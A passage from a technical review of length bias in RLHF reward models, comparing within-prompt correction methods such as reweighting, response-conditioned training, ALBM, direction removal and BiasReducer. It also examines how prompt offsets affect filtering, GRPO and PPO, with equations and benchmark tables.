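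Both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, so the method corrects a within-prompt effect. Kim and colleagues tested it on Arena votes where people had preferred a clearly shorter response. The original reward model agreed with people on 24.9% of these pairs and the retrained one on 49.3%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. On RewardBench, average accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%, and accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 71.8% to 49.1%. The retrained model lost most of its preference for length but showed little ability to judge content.

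It was still more useful for training a language model. The win rate against Llama 2 7B on AlpacaEval rose from 28.5% to 32.6%. With length control, it rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Responses also became 45% shorter.

For every prompt, the method counts a response as worse if it loses detail. This rule suits essay requests, but someone who asks for the capital of Australia may prefer an answer without a paragraph about Sydney. Asking people to judge a sample of the rewrites for each type of prompt would show where the rule fails.

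### Weights chosen from benchmark results

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweight existing pairs without deciding in advance which ones are biased. They start from a trained reward model and sample many slightly different settings of its weights. For each training pair $z$ and benchmark loss $\phi$, they then compute the susceptibility

$$\chi_z(\phi) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi,\ \ell_z - L\big]$$

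where $\ell_z$ is the loss on that pair and $L$ is the average training loss. If the settings that fit the pair unusually well also tend to do well on the benchmark, $\chi_z$ is negative, and giving the pair more weight should lower the benchmark loss. The researchers solve for the set of weights that should produce the changes they want, then retrain the model on the reweighted data.

Wang and colleagues used the RM-Bench benchmark, which presents correct and incorrect responses to each prompt in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. The correct response has the more elaborate style in the easy comparisons and the less elaborate style in the hard ones. They asked for a higher loss on the easy comparisons and a lower loss on the hard ones. The table shows the accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model, averaged over five runs.

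| Training data | Easy | Same style | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, fifteen targets | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

RM-Bench only compares responses to the same prompt, so these are within-prompt results, although they are accuracies and not slopes. A model that ignored style would be equally accurate on easy and hard comparisons. The accuracy gap between them fell from 45 points to 17 with three targets and to 29 with fifteen.

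The three-target version averages over all kinds of prompt, which hid a collapse in accuracy on safety prompts that a model should answer and not refuse. The researchers traced the collapse to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this by removing them. The fifteen-target version sets separate targets for chat, code, mathematics and two kinds of safety prompt, so it comes closest to correcting each type of prompt separately. However, RM-Bench labels responses by correctness, so the method pushes the model towards indifference to style rather than towards the actual slope of people's style preferences in each domain.

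The weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model also reduced bias in versions with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, which suggests that the weights reflect something about the data and not just one network.

### Objectives that separate the prompt from the response

The next two methods change how training uses the prompt. It helps to split the reward into three parts:

$$r(x,y) = c(x) + u(y) + v(x,y)$$

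The first part, $c(x)$, is the prompt offset. The second, $u(y)$, depends only on the response, and the third, $v$, depends on how the prompt and response fit together. A length slope shared by all prompts belongs to $u$, and differences in slope between prompts belong to $v$. An ordinary Bradley-Terry comparison removes $c$ but does not separate $u$ from $v$, so a model can fit many pairs by learning $u$ alone.

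Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, found that the choices of six reward models depended little on the prompt. The models agreed with people on 56% to 64% of test pairs, both with the right prompts and with prompts swapped at random. Each model made the same choice under both conditions in at least 85% of cases.

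Their remedy adds comparisons between two prompts for a fixed response. In the general form that Cai and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026,

$$P(x_1 \text{ suits } y \text{ better than } x_2) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\big)$$

The response is the same on both sides, so $u(y)$ cancels. To reduce this loss, the model has to take the prompt into account.

The prompts differ in an explicit length limit. Suppose the winning response to a prompt has 200 words. The researchers add a limit that the response breaks, such as 150 words or less, and train the reward model to score the response higher with the original prompt than with the limit. If the losing response has 120 words, they add a limit that it meets and train the model to score it higher with the limit than without. The model trains on these comparisons together with the ordinary pairs.

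Training needs comparisons in which the response meets an added limit as well as ones in which it breaks the limit, although it isn't obvious why meeting an extra condition should raise a score. Prompt offsets don't cancel when the prompts differ, so a model trained only on broken limits could succeed by giving a low offset to every prompt with a limit. Cai and colleagues observed this pattern when they left out the limits that responses met. The model then scored responses lower whenever the prompt contained a limit, even one that the response satisfied, and did no better than chance at identifying which response obeyed a limit.

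To test the full method, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the better response longer and once with it shorter. A model that always chose the longer response would score 50%. Averaged over six base models, ordinary training scored 58.0%, *ODIN* 61.6% and the response-conditioned version 71.3%. In reinforcement learning with 7-billion-parameter reward models, the response-conditioned version led to responses 54% shorter than ordinary training did. The resulting language model won 49% of comparisons with the model it started from, compared with 40% under ordinary training.

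These are within-prompt gains, but they are averaged over all the test prompts. The added comparisons teach the model to follow length limits stated in the prompt. A question about a capital city implies a short answer without stating a limit, and the experiments don't show whether the model learned to infer one.

Mao and colleagues work with $u$ directly. For two responses to a prompt, they define the prompt-free part of the reward gap, $\Delta u$, as the number that satisfies

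$$E_x\big[\sigma(\Delta r(x) - \Delta u)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Here $\Delta r(x)$ is the reward gap between the two responses if the prompt were $x$, and the average is over prompts that could have produced both responses. Suppose three prompts are equally plausible and give gaps of 3, 1 and −1. Then $\Delta u$ is 1, because after subtracting it the model favours neither response on average. If the original prompt gives the gap of 3, the prompt-free part is 1 and the part that depends on the prompt is 2. The left-hand side always falls as $\Delta u$ rises, so a binary search finds $\Delta u$ without a second model.

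The prompt-free part of the reward depends only on the response, so it can determine which of two responses to a prompt scores higher. A prompt offset cannot, because it is the same for all responses to that prompt.

During training, Mao and colleagues compute $\Delta u$, the winner's $u$ minus the loser's, for each pair in a batch and split the pairs into a low and a high group. They update the model on the low group and return the high group to the pool, from which those pairs may be drawn again. If the model has started to favour long responses whatever the prompt, pairs with a longer winner have a high $\Delta u$, and training shifts to pairs with a shorter winner. The effect is similar to balancing, but it depends on what the model has learned so far.

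In the experiment where the longer response won 80% of training pairs, this correction raised the RewardBench score from 50.6% to 55.8%. With the conflicting length instructions described earlier, it recovered nearly all the accuracy that ordinary training had lost, reaching 51.6%. On 300,000 pairs from ordinary datasets, it raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 66% to 75% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

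The method weakens a shared length slope and lets slopes differ between prompts, as a within-prompt correction should. But the preference for good writing is also largely prompt-free, so the method weakens that too. The split also depends on which prompts count as plausible. If only one prompt could have produced the two responses, the whole reward gap between them counts as prompt-free, even if the model used the prompt in scoring them. The benchmark scores don't show whether the slopes for particular types of prompt moved closer to people's.

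### A length score weighted by the prompt

Bu and colleagues' own method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), builds prompt-specific slopes into the network. Three small output layers share one language model, and the reward is

$$r(x,y) = q(x,y) + g(x)\,l(x,y)$$

where $q$ is a quality score, $l$ is a length score, and $g$ is a weight that depends only on the prompt. If $l$ rises by a fixed amount per word and $q$ doesn't vary with length, the slope for a prompt is proportional to $g(x)$. The network could then learn a positive weight for essay requests and a negative one for factual questions, without anyone sorting the prompts into types.

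The training loss has four parts. The combined reward has to predict people's choices, and so do $q$ and $l$ separately. A correlation term pushes $l$ to correlate with the number of tokens and $q$ not to. The last term keeps the output weights for $q$ and $l$ orthogonal.

The correlation term is a weak point because Bu and colleagues compute it over all responses in a batch, regardless of prompt. The network can bring this pooled correlation to zero by slightly lowering the quality scores of all responses to prompts with long answers. This changes only prompt offsets, so it doesn't affect the terms that predict choices, and $q$ can keep its length slope within every prompt. If 96% of the variation in length lies across prompts, an across-prompt slope 4% as large as the within-prompt slope, with the opposite sign, is enough. Subtracting each pair's average from $q$ and from length before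 computing the correlation would prevent this with almost no extra computation.

On WebGPT, ALBM raised accuracy from 62.2% to 63.2% for a reward model built on Vicuna-7B. With two other base models, it lowered accuracy slightly, from 64.5% to 63.3% and from 63.3% to 62.9%. It did better than balancing and *ODIN* with all three base models.

The paper also reports error rates for queries it calls length-neutral and length-sensitive. ALBM cut errors on the first group from 64% to 47% and raised them on the second from 19% to 30%. However, a query is classed as length-neutral if the shorter response won, so the groups depend on the votes and not on the prompts. Any reduction in the length slope, including one from a global penalty, would lower the first error rate and raise the second. These figures therefore don't show that $g$ identifies the prompts where people want brevity.

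A smaller test is the only experiment on these methods that compares a corrected model's length preference with people's for several kinds of prompt. The researchers used Reddit questions from four forums, about academia, cooking, baking and legal advice. They lengthened one response and shortened the other, then did the reverse, and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. ALBM's sensitivity to length followed the differences in human ratings between the forums more closely than that of *ODIN* or the ordinary model, but four forums are too few to settle the matter.

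### Penalties after training

Developers can also correct a finished model without retraining it. One option is to measure length from the prompt's average:

$$r'_{ij} = r_{ij} - c\,(x_{ij} - \bar{x}_i) = r_{ij} - c\,x_{ij} + c\,\bar{x}_i$$

The last term is a prompt offset, so this penalty ranks responses to one prompt the same way as a global penalty with the same $c$. Centring still helps because it leaves each prompt's average score unchanged. It also encourages the developer to estimate $c$ from centred data too, which would have given the right sign in the six-response example.

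Dividing the centred length by its standard deviation within each prompt changes the slope more for some prompts than for others. If the standard deviation is 100 words for an essay prompt and 20 for a factual question, the penalty per word is five times as large for the factual question. But this difference depends on how much the sampled responses vary in length, not on what people want.

A penalty whose size depends on the type of prompt can correct unequal slopes. For type $g$, the right size is the error itself:

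$$r' = r - c_g\,x, \qquad c_g = \beta_{W,g}^{\text{reward model}} - \beta_{W,g}^{\text{human}}$$

In the example, this subtracts 1.33 points per hundred words from factual answers and adds 0.17 to essays, so that both slopes match people's. The penalty can be calculated from the previous section's regression of votes on the reward gap and length gap, as $c_g = -\delta_g/\kappa_g$. For the overconfident model, with $\kappa_g = 0.5$ and $\delta_g = -0.1$, the penalty is 0.2 per hundred words. It lowers the model's slope from 0.6 to 0.4, and multiplying by $\kappa_g$ to correct the scale gives the human slope of 0.2.

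Estimating a separate penalty for each type requires votes for that type, and a noisy estimate can do more harm than a common penalty. If the errors for different types vary around their average with standard deviation $\tau$, a common penalty leaves errors of about $\tau$. Separate penalties leave errors of about their standard error, so they help only if that is smaller than $\tau$. Shrinking each penalty towards the average, as a hierarchical model does, is usually better than either.

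The developer should determine the type from the prompt alone, since otherwise two responses to the same prompt could get different penalties. If the developer mistakes an essay request for a factual question, the corrected reward has a slope of −0.5 on that prompt, while people's preferences have a slope of +1. When the type is unclear, the developer can limit such errors by averaging the penalties, weighted by the probability of each type.

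### Removing a length direction

A penalty on the word count can't tell padding from detail. *One Bias After Another* instead changes the reward model's hidden state $h$, the internal numbers from which it computes its score as $r = w \cdot h$ plus a constant. The researchers average the hidden states of long responses and of short ones, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction $p$ that points from short towards long. They then remove the part of every hidden state that lies along it, which changes the reward to

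$$r' = r - (w \cdot p)(p \cdot h)$$

This is a within-prompt correction because they compare long and short responses to the same prompt. For AlpacaEval, they used the longest two and the shortest two of the 64 responses to each training prompt. Anything the responses to a prompt all share, such as its topic, appears equally in both averages and cancels. If they had taken the longest and shortest responses in the whole collection, $p$ would also have pointed from factual answers towards essays.

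On new AlpacaEval prompts, the method removed nearly all of DeBERTa's average within-prompt length correlation but only about a third of Skywork-Llama-8B's. In best-of-64 selection, the corrected models had an average win rate of 51.1% against their uncorrected versions. Every model's win rate was above 50% except AllenAI's, which was 46.2%. The correction had removed most of that model's mild length penalty, and the penalty may have been useful on these prompts. On mathematics problems, accuracy rose by 0.7 points on average, and nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa.

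The factor $w \cdot p$ is the same for every prompt. If $p \cdot h$ rises equally fast with length for essays and factual answers, removing the direction amounts to another global length penalty. If it rises faster for one type, the slope of reward against length changes more for that type, but not necessarily by the amount needed. A developer could fit a separate direction for each type of prompt, or remove the direction only partially for some types. The paper varies the strength of removal when it corrects for expressions of confidence, and the best strength differs between models.

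### Edits selected for each dataset

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) also edit the weights that turn the hidden state into a score, but for several features, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery. They train an encoder on the differences between preferred and rejected responses, using measured differences and controlled rewrites to tie one internal coordinate to each feature. They then find the direction in which hidden states vary with each coordinate and reduce the score's dependence on that direction. They choose the edit strength that changes scores most without lowering accuracy on held-out pairs by more than a set amount.

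For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the features by how strongly the reward varies with each one and how much each edit would change the scores. It then applies the edits for the highest-ranked features. It needs responses and scores but no human votes.

Averaged over five reward models, accuracy rose from 52.5% to 60.8% on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, from 32.8% to 50.8% on Arena votes where style conflicts with preference, and from 67.0% to 73.9% on JudgeBiasBench. When Liu and colleagues used an edited reward model to train a 4-billion-parameter language model, its responses averaged 285 words instead of 331, and another language model rated their quality slightly higher.

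The comparisons are between responses to the same prompt, so the edits clearly change within-prompt choices. But on pairs where the preferred response has the plainer style, accuracy rises whenever the preference for style falls, even if it falls too far. The opposite pairs therefore matter too. In Wang and colleagues' results, a 14-point gain on hard comparisons came with a 14-point loss on easy ones.

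To choose its edits, BiasReducer also finds and ranks directions using variation across all responses, regardless of prompt. A feature that varies mainly across prompts could therefore rank highly and lead to an edit that mostly changes prompt offsets. Subtracting each prompt's average from the hidden states and scores would prevent this.

With that change, a developer could treat each type of prompt as its own dataset and apply different edits to each. This would not take much data, since 100 examples were enough to reproduce the selection from the full dataset in 89% of trials. But the edits only reduce a preference, so they can't help where people want more length than the model rewards.

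### Which remedy fits which problem

The table assumes that the developer has measured slopes within prompts, separately for each type, and compared them with human votes.

| Problem | Remedy | Support |
|---|---|---|
| High pooled correlation, but the right slopes within prompts | No correction | Derivation |
| The same length error on every type of prompt | One penalty estimated within prompts, or removing a length direction | Derivation; within-prompt correlations in *One Bias After Another* |
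| Different errors on known types of prompt | A separate penalty for each type | Derivation |
| Too few informative votes on some types | Responses of varied length, with more weight on those types | Derivation |
| Reward for padding that adds no content | Pairs with the same meaning at different lengths | Accuracy and win rates from Kim and colleagues |
| Nearly the same choices whatever the prompt | Giving priority to pairs with a small prompt-free gap | Benchmark accuracy from Mao and colleagues |
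| Stated length limits ignored | Comparing prompts for a fixed response | Length-balanced test pairs from Cai and colleagues |
| Slopes that vary in ways nobody has sorted into types | A prompt-weighted length score, with the correlation term centred | Mixed accuracy and a four-forum test from Bu and colleagues; centring untested |
| Style outweighing correctness in some domains | Reweighting training pairs with separate targets for each domain | RM-Bench accuracy from Wang and colleagues |
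| Several biased features and no new votes | Edits selected for each type of prompt from centred data | Same-prompt accuracy from Liu and colleagues; selection by type untested |

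## Comparing reward scores across prompts

Developers also use reward scores to compare responses to different prompts, for example when they keep only the highest-scoring responses for a training set. Pairwise training gives little basis for these comparisons because it doesn't determine the offset shared by all responses to a prompt. An answer that names a capital city and scores 5 isn't necessarily better than an essay that scores 2.

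### Uses that depend on the offset

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski classify uses of reward scores by whether adding a constant to every score for one prompt changes the result. The table adds reinforcement learning and prompt ranking to their list.

| Use | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Best-of-n selection | None |
| Comparing language models' average scores on the same prompts | None |
| Reinforcement learning that subtracts each prompt's mean reward | None |
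| Reinforcement learning with PPO | None on the ideal result, but possible in practice |
| Normalising rewards over a batch of different prompts | Changes the size and sign of the rewards |
| Keeping responses above a threshold, or the top fraction of a dataset | Changes which responses remain |
| Comparing average scores on different prompts | Can change the order |
| Ranking prompts by difficulty | Can change the order |

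Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a capital-city question 2.0 and 0.5, and two essays for another prompt 2.2 and 0.4. A second model gives the same scores but adds 3 to both capital-city answers. Both models have the same Bradley-Terry loss because the score gaps within each prompt are the same, 1.5 and 1.8. The last two columns show the second model's scores after two kinds of normalisation.

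| Response | Original score | Score with offset | Normalised over all four | Minus the prompt's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city, better | 2.0 | 5.0 | +1.32 | +0.75 |
| Capital city, worse | 0.5 | 3.5 | +0.43 | −0.75 |
| Essay, better | 2.2 | 2.2 | −0.34 | +0.90 |
| Essay, worse | 0.4 | 0.4 | −1.40 | −0.90 |

A developer who wants to keep half the responses can set a threshold of 1 on the original scores, which keeps the better response to each prompt. With the offset, keeping half requires a threshold of about 3, which keeps the worse capital-city answer and drops the better essay.

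Developers can avoid the problem by keeping the best response to each prompt or by filtering pairs by the score gap between their two responses. But neither method can remove prompts whose responses are all bad, and developers often want a threshold for that purpose.

Thresholds also transfer poorly between datasets. For each of six released reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a score threshold that kept 30% of the responses to half of the prompts in HelpSteer's validation set. On the other half, the same thresholds kept 26% to 35%. On HelpSteer2, they kept 46% to 60% for five of the six models. Some of this increase may come from better responses in HelpSteer2 rather than from offsets.

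Developers who rank prompts by difficulty usually treat a low average reward score as a sign of a hard prompt. On single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts, all the released reward models that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested scored responses to the longer half of the prompts lower on average, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. Human ratings showed no clear difference between the two halves. A developer who used low scores to find hard prompts would therefore tend to pick long ones.

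### Offsets in reinforcement learning

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several responses to each prompt and subtracts their average reward from each response's reward. This removes the offset, as the last column of the table shows. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which doesn't reintroduce the offset.

Normalising scores over a batch of different prompts subtracts the same mean from every score. In the example, the worse capital-city answer ends up with a positive reward and the better essay with a negative one. Unless the algorithm also subtracts a baseline for each prompt, an update on these four responses would make the worse answer more probable and the better essay less probable. The offset also increases the standard deviation of the batch, so the normalised gap between the two capital-city answers shrinks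 from 1.81 with the original scores to 0.89. The difference between answers to the same prompt therefore has less influence on training.

PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a long-established algorithm for RLHF, is harder to classify. If it could perfectly maximise the reward minus the penalty for drifting from the starting model $\pi_0$, the trained model would be

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\lambda}}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y')/\lambda}}$$

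An offset $c(x)$ multiplies the numerator and the denominator by $e^{c(x)/\lambda}$ and cancels. The ideal result therefore doesn't depend on offsets.

PPO estimates the expected reward for each prompt with a second network, the value model $V(x)$, and updates the language model according to $R(x,y) - V(x)$. If $V$ is accurate, it rises by $c(x)$ along with the reward, and the difference stays the same. But early in training, $V$ hasn't yet learned the offset. With an offset of +3, the difference is 3 points too high for every response to the capital-city question, so the update raises the probability of whichever responses the model happened to sample.

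In the basic policy gradient, a reward offset shared by all responses to a prompt doesn't change the expected update, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to 1. The offset does add noise, which can be large when a batch has only one or two responses per prompt. PPO also limits the size of each update by clipping, so the offset's effects need not cancel exactly even on average.

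Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO can make different updates for two reward models that differ only in their offsets, when the value model starts from the same point in both cases. Their algorithm, P3O, uses only the difference in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so its updates don't depend on offsets. GPT-4 preferred P3O's responses to PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons. This result doesn't show how much harm offsets cause, because the algorithms differ in other ways and Wu and colleagues did not vary the offsets.

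### Offsets carry some information

A trained network has to produce some offset for every prompt, and it scores all prompts with the same function. If clear, accurate responses win on many prompts, the network may learn to give such responses high scores on every prompt. A prompt with good responses then gets a high average score.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this by taking the 30% of 1,512 HelpSteer responses that each reward model scored highest and averaging their human helpfulness ratings, which run from 0 to 4. Random selection would give an average of 2.83, and sorting by the human ratings themselves would give 3.73. The averages were 3.20 to 3.27 for three reward models trained on pairs and 3.28 to 3.33 for three trained on ratings, but two of the latter had HelpSteer ratings in their training data.

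Reward models trained on pairs are therefore usable for filtering, though far from ideal. Most of the shortfall came from taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others. Changing how many were taken from each prompt, with the rankings within prompts left as they were, could have raised the averages by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Perfect rankings within prompts would have added only about 0.04 to 0.06 more.

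### Ratings on a common scale

Ratings provide information about offsets if annotators apply the same standard to every prompt. Squared-error training on ratings includes a term for the gap between a prompt's average score and its average rating. Leaving out this term slightly improved accuracy within prompts, but the term helps with filtering. In the experiment on the original HelpSteer, the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with the term selected responses with an average rating of 3.35, compared with 3.23 without it. The result was also 3.23 when each prompt's target was the average rating of some other prompt, so the benefit came from having the right averages.

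Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also compared training on ratings with Bradley-Terry training, using pairs from HelpSteer2. Models trained on ratings selected HelpSteer responses with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for Bradley-Terry models. Their accuracy within prompts was similar, at 68.1% and 66.8%, and that gap could be due to chance. A benchmark of same-prompt comparisons would therefore have shown little of the difference between the two kinds of model.

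If all annotators rated a shared set of responses to varied prompts, a developer could correct for differences in how harshly they rate, but not for a standard they all share, such as expecting more from a story than from a factual answer.

### An outside option

As noted earlier, Arena's "both bad" votes carry some information about offsets. In the model that Fradkin and colleagues fit, leaving out differences between users, the probability of such a vote is

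$$P(\text{both bad} \mid i) = \frac{e^{v_i}}{e^{v_i} + e^{r_{ij}} + e^{r_{ik}}}$$

where $v_i$ is the value of rejecting both responses to prompt $i$. If $v_i$ is 0 and the responses score 1 and 0, people reject both 21% of the time. Adding 3 to both scores lowers this to 1.3%, but raising $v_i$ by 3 as well brings it back to 21%.

The votes therefore show only how far each score lies above or below the standard people apply to that prompt. This is enough for a filter that removes unacceptable responses. A developer can set $v_i$ to 0 for every prompt during training, so that a score of 0 means a response is as good as rejecting both. But if an answer naming a capital city and an essay then both score 2, they are equally far above their own standards and may still differ in value.

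Annotators could provide more information about each prompt's standard by marking each response as acceptable or unacceptable in addition to choosing the better one.

### Anchor responses

An anchor is a fixed response to a prompt, against which other responses to that prompt are compared. *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) uses a ground-truth answer as the anchor and defines the reward for a new response as the probability that it beats this answer. With Bradley-Terry scores, this probability would be $\sigma(r(x,y) - r(x,y^*))$, where $y^*$ is the anchor, and any offset shared by all responses to the prompt cancels.

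The results are comparable across prompts only if the anchors are equally good. A response that is 1 point better than its anchor has a 73% chance of winning. If the anchor were 2 points better, the same response would have a 27% chance. A collection with excellent anchors for essays and mediocre ones for factual questions would make the essays look worse than they are relative to the factual answers.

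Modrzejewski and Radzikowski had two small language models write six responses each to every HelpSteer prompt, and subtracted the average score of these twelve responses from the score of each response they wanted to filter. This left the rankings within prompts unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected responses for all six reward models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. For Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the average fell from 3.27 to 2.94, close to the 2.83 expected from random selection.

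A likely reason is that small language models write better responses to some prompts than to others. Subtracting the average score of their responses removes the offset, but also removes the information that all the responses to a prompt are good. The researchers then fitted separate weights for this reference average and for each response's distance from it, much as Mundlak's regression separates within-group and between-group effects. This performed about the same as using the raw scores.

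The better filter may not matter much for the final language model. The researchers fine-tuned language models on data selected with raw scores and with centred scores, and detected no difference between the results. But neither dataset clearly improved the starting model, so the test had little chance of detecting a difference.

### Comparisons between different prompts

A developer can also ask annotators directly whether one prompt's response is better than another prompt's. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of the paper on Bradley-Terry models discussed earlier, tests this with simulated annotators. Six language models wrote responses to prompts from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless datasets. An existing "golden" reward model then supplied 40,000 comparisons, which were wrong more often when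 the two responses had similar scores. In one condition, both responses in a pair answered the same prompt. In the other, the researchers drew two responses at random from the whole dataset, each with its own prompt.

They trained small reward models on each set of comparisons and used them to choose the best of 500 responses to new prompts. The models trained on cross-prompt pairs chose responses with higher golden scores, for both datasets and across the six language models. Best-of-500 selection only uses rankings within prompts, so the cross-prompt pairs improved within-prompt ranking, which same-prompt pairs are supposed to teach.

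Sun and colleagues explain this by the size of the quality gap between the two responses. Two random responses to one prompt are often about equally good, and annotators make more mistakes on close comparisons. Suppose the true score gaps between responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of 1. Annotators who follow the Bradley-Terry model then choose the better response 67.5% of the time. If prompt averages vary as much as responses do within a prompt, the gaps between responses to different prompts have a standard deviation of 1.41, and accuracy rises to 72.5%. Sun and colleagues prove that annotators label cross-prompt pairs at least as accurately on average as same-prompt pairs when scores within each prompt follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution and annotators' accuracy rises with the gap at a diminishing rate.

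To test the explanation further, the researchers ranked ten responses to each prompt by golden score and formed same-prompt pairs from either the two middle responses or the best and the worst. Training on the middle pairs often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped a great deal. Cross-prompt pairs had much less advantage over the best-and-worst pairs, though they did no evident harm. Randomly chosen same-prompt pairs had score gaps about as small as the middle pairs, which suggests that ordinary datasets could benefit from cross-prompt pairs.

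The simulation assumes that annotators can compare responses to different prompts as reliably as responses to the same prompt when the score gap is the same. People may find it much harder to judge whether an answer naming a capital city is better than an essay. The golden model's scores also include prompt offsets. If that model was trained on pairs, these offsets are partly arbitrary, and the simulated cross-prompt labels reproduce them. A label that is better by the theorem's measure is not always more useful, because part of the larger score gap comes from differences between prompts, which don't help to rank responses within a prompt.

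### Responses written for other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) also mix responses from different prompts, but compare them under a single prompt. For each prompt in a preference dataset, they take the preferred and rejected responses to two other randomly chosen prompts. They always label a response written for the prompt as preferred over one written for another prompt. They label two responses written for other prompts as a tie, and the original pair keeps its label.

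These rules make it harder for a reward model to succeed by scoring responses without using the prompt. A long, heavily formatted essay wins under its own prompt and loses under others, so its length and formatting alone don't predict the result. The extra pairs therefore weaken $u(y)$, the part of the reward that depends only on the response, and strengthen $v(x,y)$, the part that depends on how the response fits the prompt.

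The rules produce fourteen extra examples per original pair. Liu and colleagues scored a random half of them with an ordinary reward model and kept those where the model's predicted probability differed from the label by at least 0.2. This expanded the dataset from about 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. The table compares 9-billion-parameter models trained on the original and the expanded data.

| Measure | Original data | Expanded data |
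|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, ordinary chat | 97.8% | 96.5% |
| RewardBench, difficult chat | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| RewardBench, safety | 78.5% | 83.9% |
| RewardBench, reasoning | 94.6% | 90.6% |
| Best-of-64 length, in characters | 2,992 | 1,770 |
| Best-of-64 length-controlled win rate | 40.5% | 62.8% |

The shorter selections and higher win rates suggest that the original model relied too much on length. But the extra training examples also changed the model in other ways, and accuracy on reasoning fell by 4 points.

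The labels are based on the assumption that even a rejected response is acceptable for its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it in reply to that prompt. This isn't always true. If the rejected response gives dangerous instructions, a polite refusal written for another prompt may be better. Two prompts can also be so similar that a response to one answers the other, perhaps better than the rejected response does. Filtering doesn't remove such cases, and may even increase their share of the data, because it keeps the examples where the ordinary model's ranking differs from the label.

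The method also doesn't determine prompt offsets, because each comparison is between two responses to the same prompt. Liu and colleagues used a model that takes both responses as input and outputs a preference, without scoring either one separately.

### Keeping the across-prompt length effect out

Cross-prompt comparisons restore the confounding that same-prompt pairs remove. For responses to two different prompts, the difference in reward is

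$$q_1 - q_2 + b(x_1 - x_2)$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the prompts' baselines, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the lengths of the responses, and $b$ is the within-prompt slope. As in pooled ratings, the length slope moves towards the across-prompt effect if prompts with longer responses have higher baselines.

The six responses from the earlier example form fifteen pairs. The shorter response has the higher rating in all three same-prompt pairs, while the longer one does in all twelve cross-prompt pairs. A model with length as its only feature would learn from the cross-prompt pairs to prefer longer responses, and so would rank all three same-prompt pairs wrongly. Regressing the rating gap on the length gap over all fifteen pairs gives exactly the pooled slope of +0.006. As with training on ratings, a network that reads the prompt can avoid learning this preference only as far as the prompt's text predicts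 the baselines. Sun and colleagues measured the golden scores of selected responses, not length slopes, so their results don't show how large this effect was.

The pairs in *RRM* have a different risk. The baselines cancel, but a response written for another prompt often has an unusual length for the prompt it appears under. For example, a 50-word answer to a question about a capital city beats a 600-word essay under that question, while the essay wins under its own prompt. A reward model can learn from such pairs to reward whatever length is typical for each kind of prompt. People may prefer similar lengths, but the reward model learns them from what language models happened to write. If those models write overly long answers to factual questions, the reward model learns to treat long answers to such questions as normal. Choosing responses of similar length from other prompts would reduce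 this risk, and Liu and colleagues suggest matching such features as future work.

Matching by length also helps with cross-prompt comparisons, because a length gap near zero can't explain which response wins. But a 200-word response may be unusually long for one prompt and unusually short for the other, so matched pairs can be unrepresentative. An alternative is to add Mundlak's term to the model:

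$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \sigma\big(\beta(x_1 - x_2) + \gamma(\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2)\big)$$

Here $\bar{x}_1$ and $\bar{x}_2$ are the average lengths of responses to the two prompts. They don't cancel in cross-prompt pairs, so $\gamma$ can absorb the part of the baselines that varies with average length. In the six-response example, $\beta$ would correctly be negative.

The safest approach is to train the ranking on same-prompt pairs, freeze it, and use cross-prompt judgements to fit only an offset that depends on the prompt. The second step can't change how responses to the same prompt are ranked, so it can't introduce a length error into those rankings. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried a version of this with ratings, predicting a correction from an embedding of each prompt. The correction gave no clear improvement over raw scores in selecting HelpSteer responses, but they fitted it on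 only about 190 prompts at a time.
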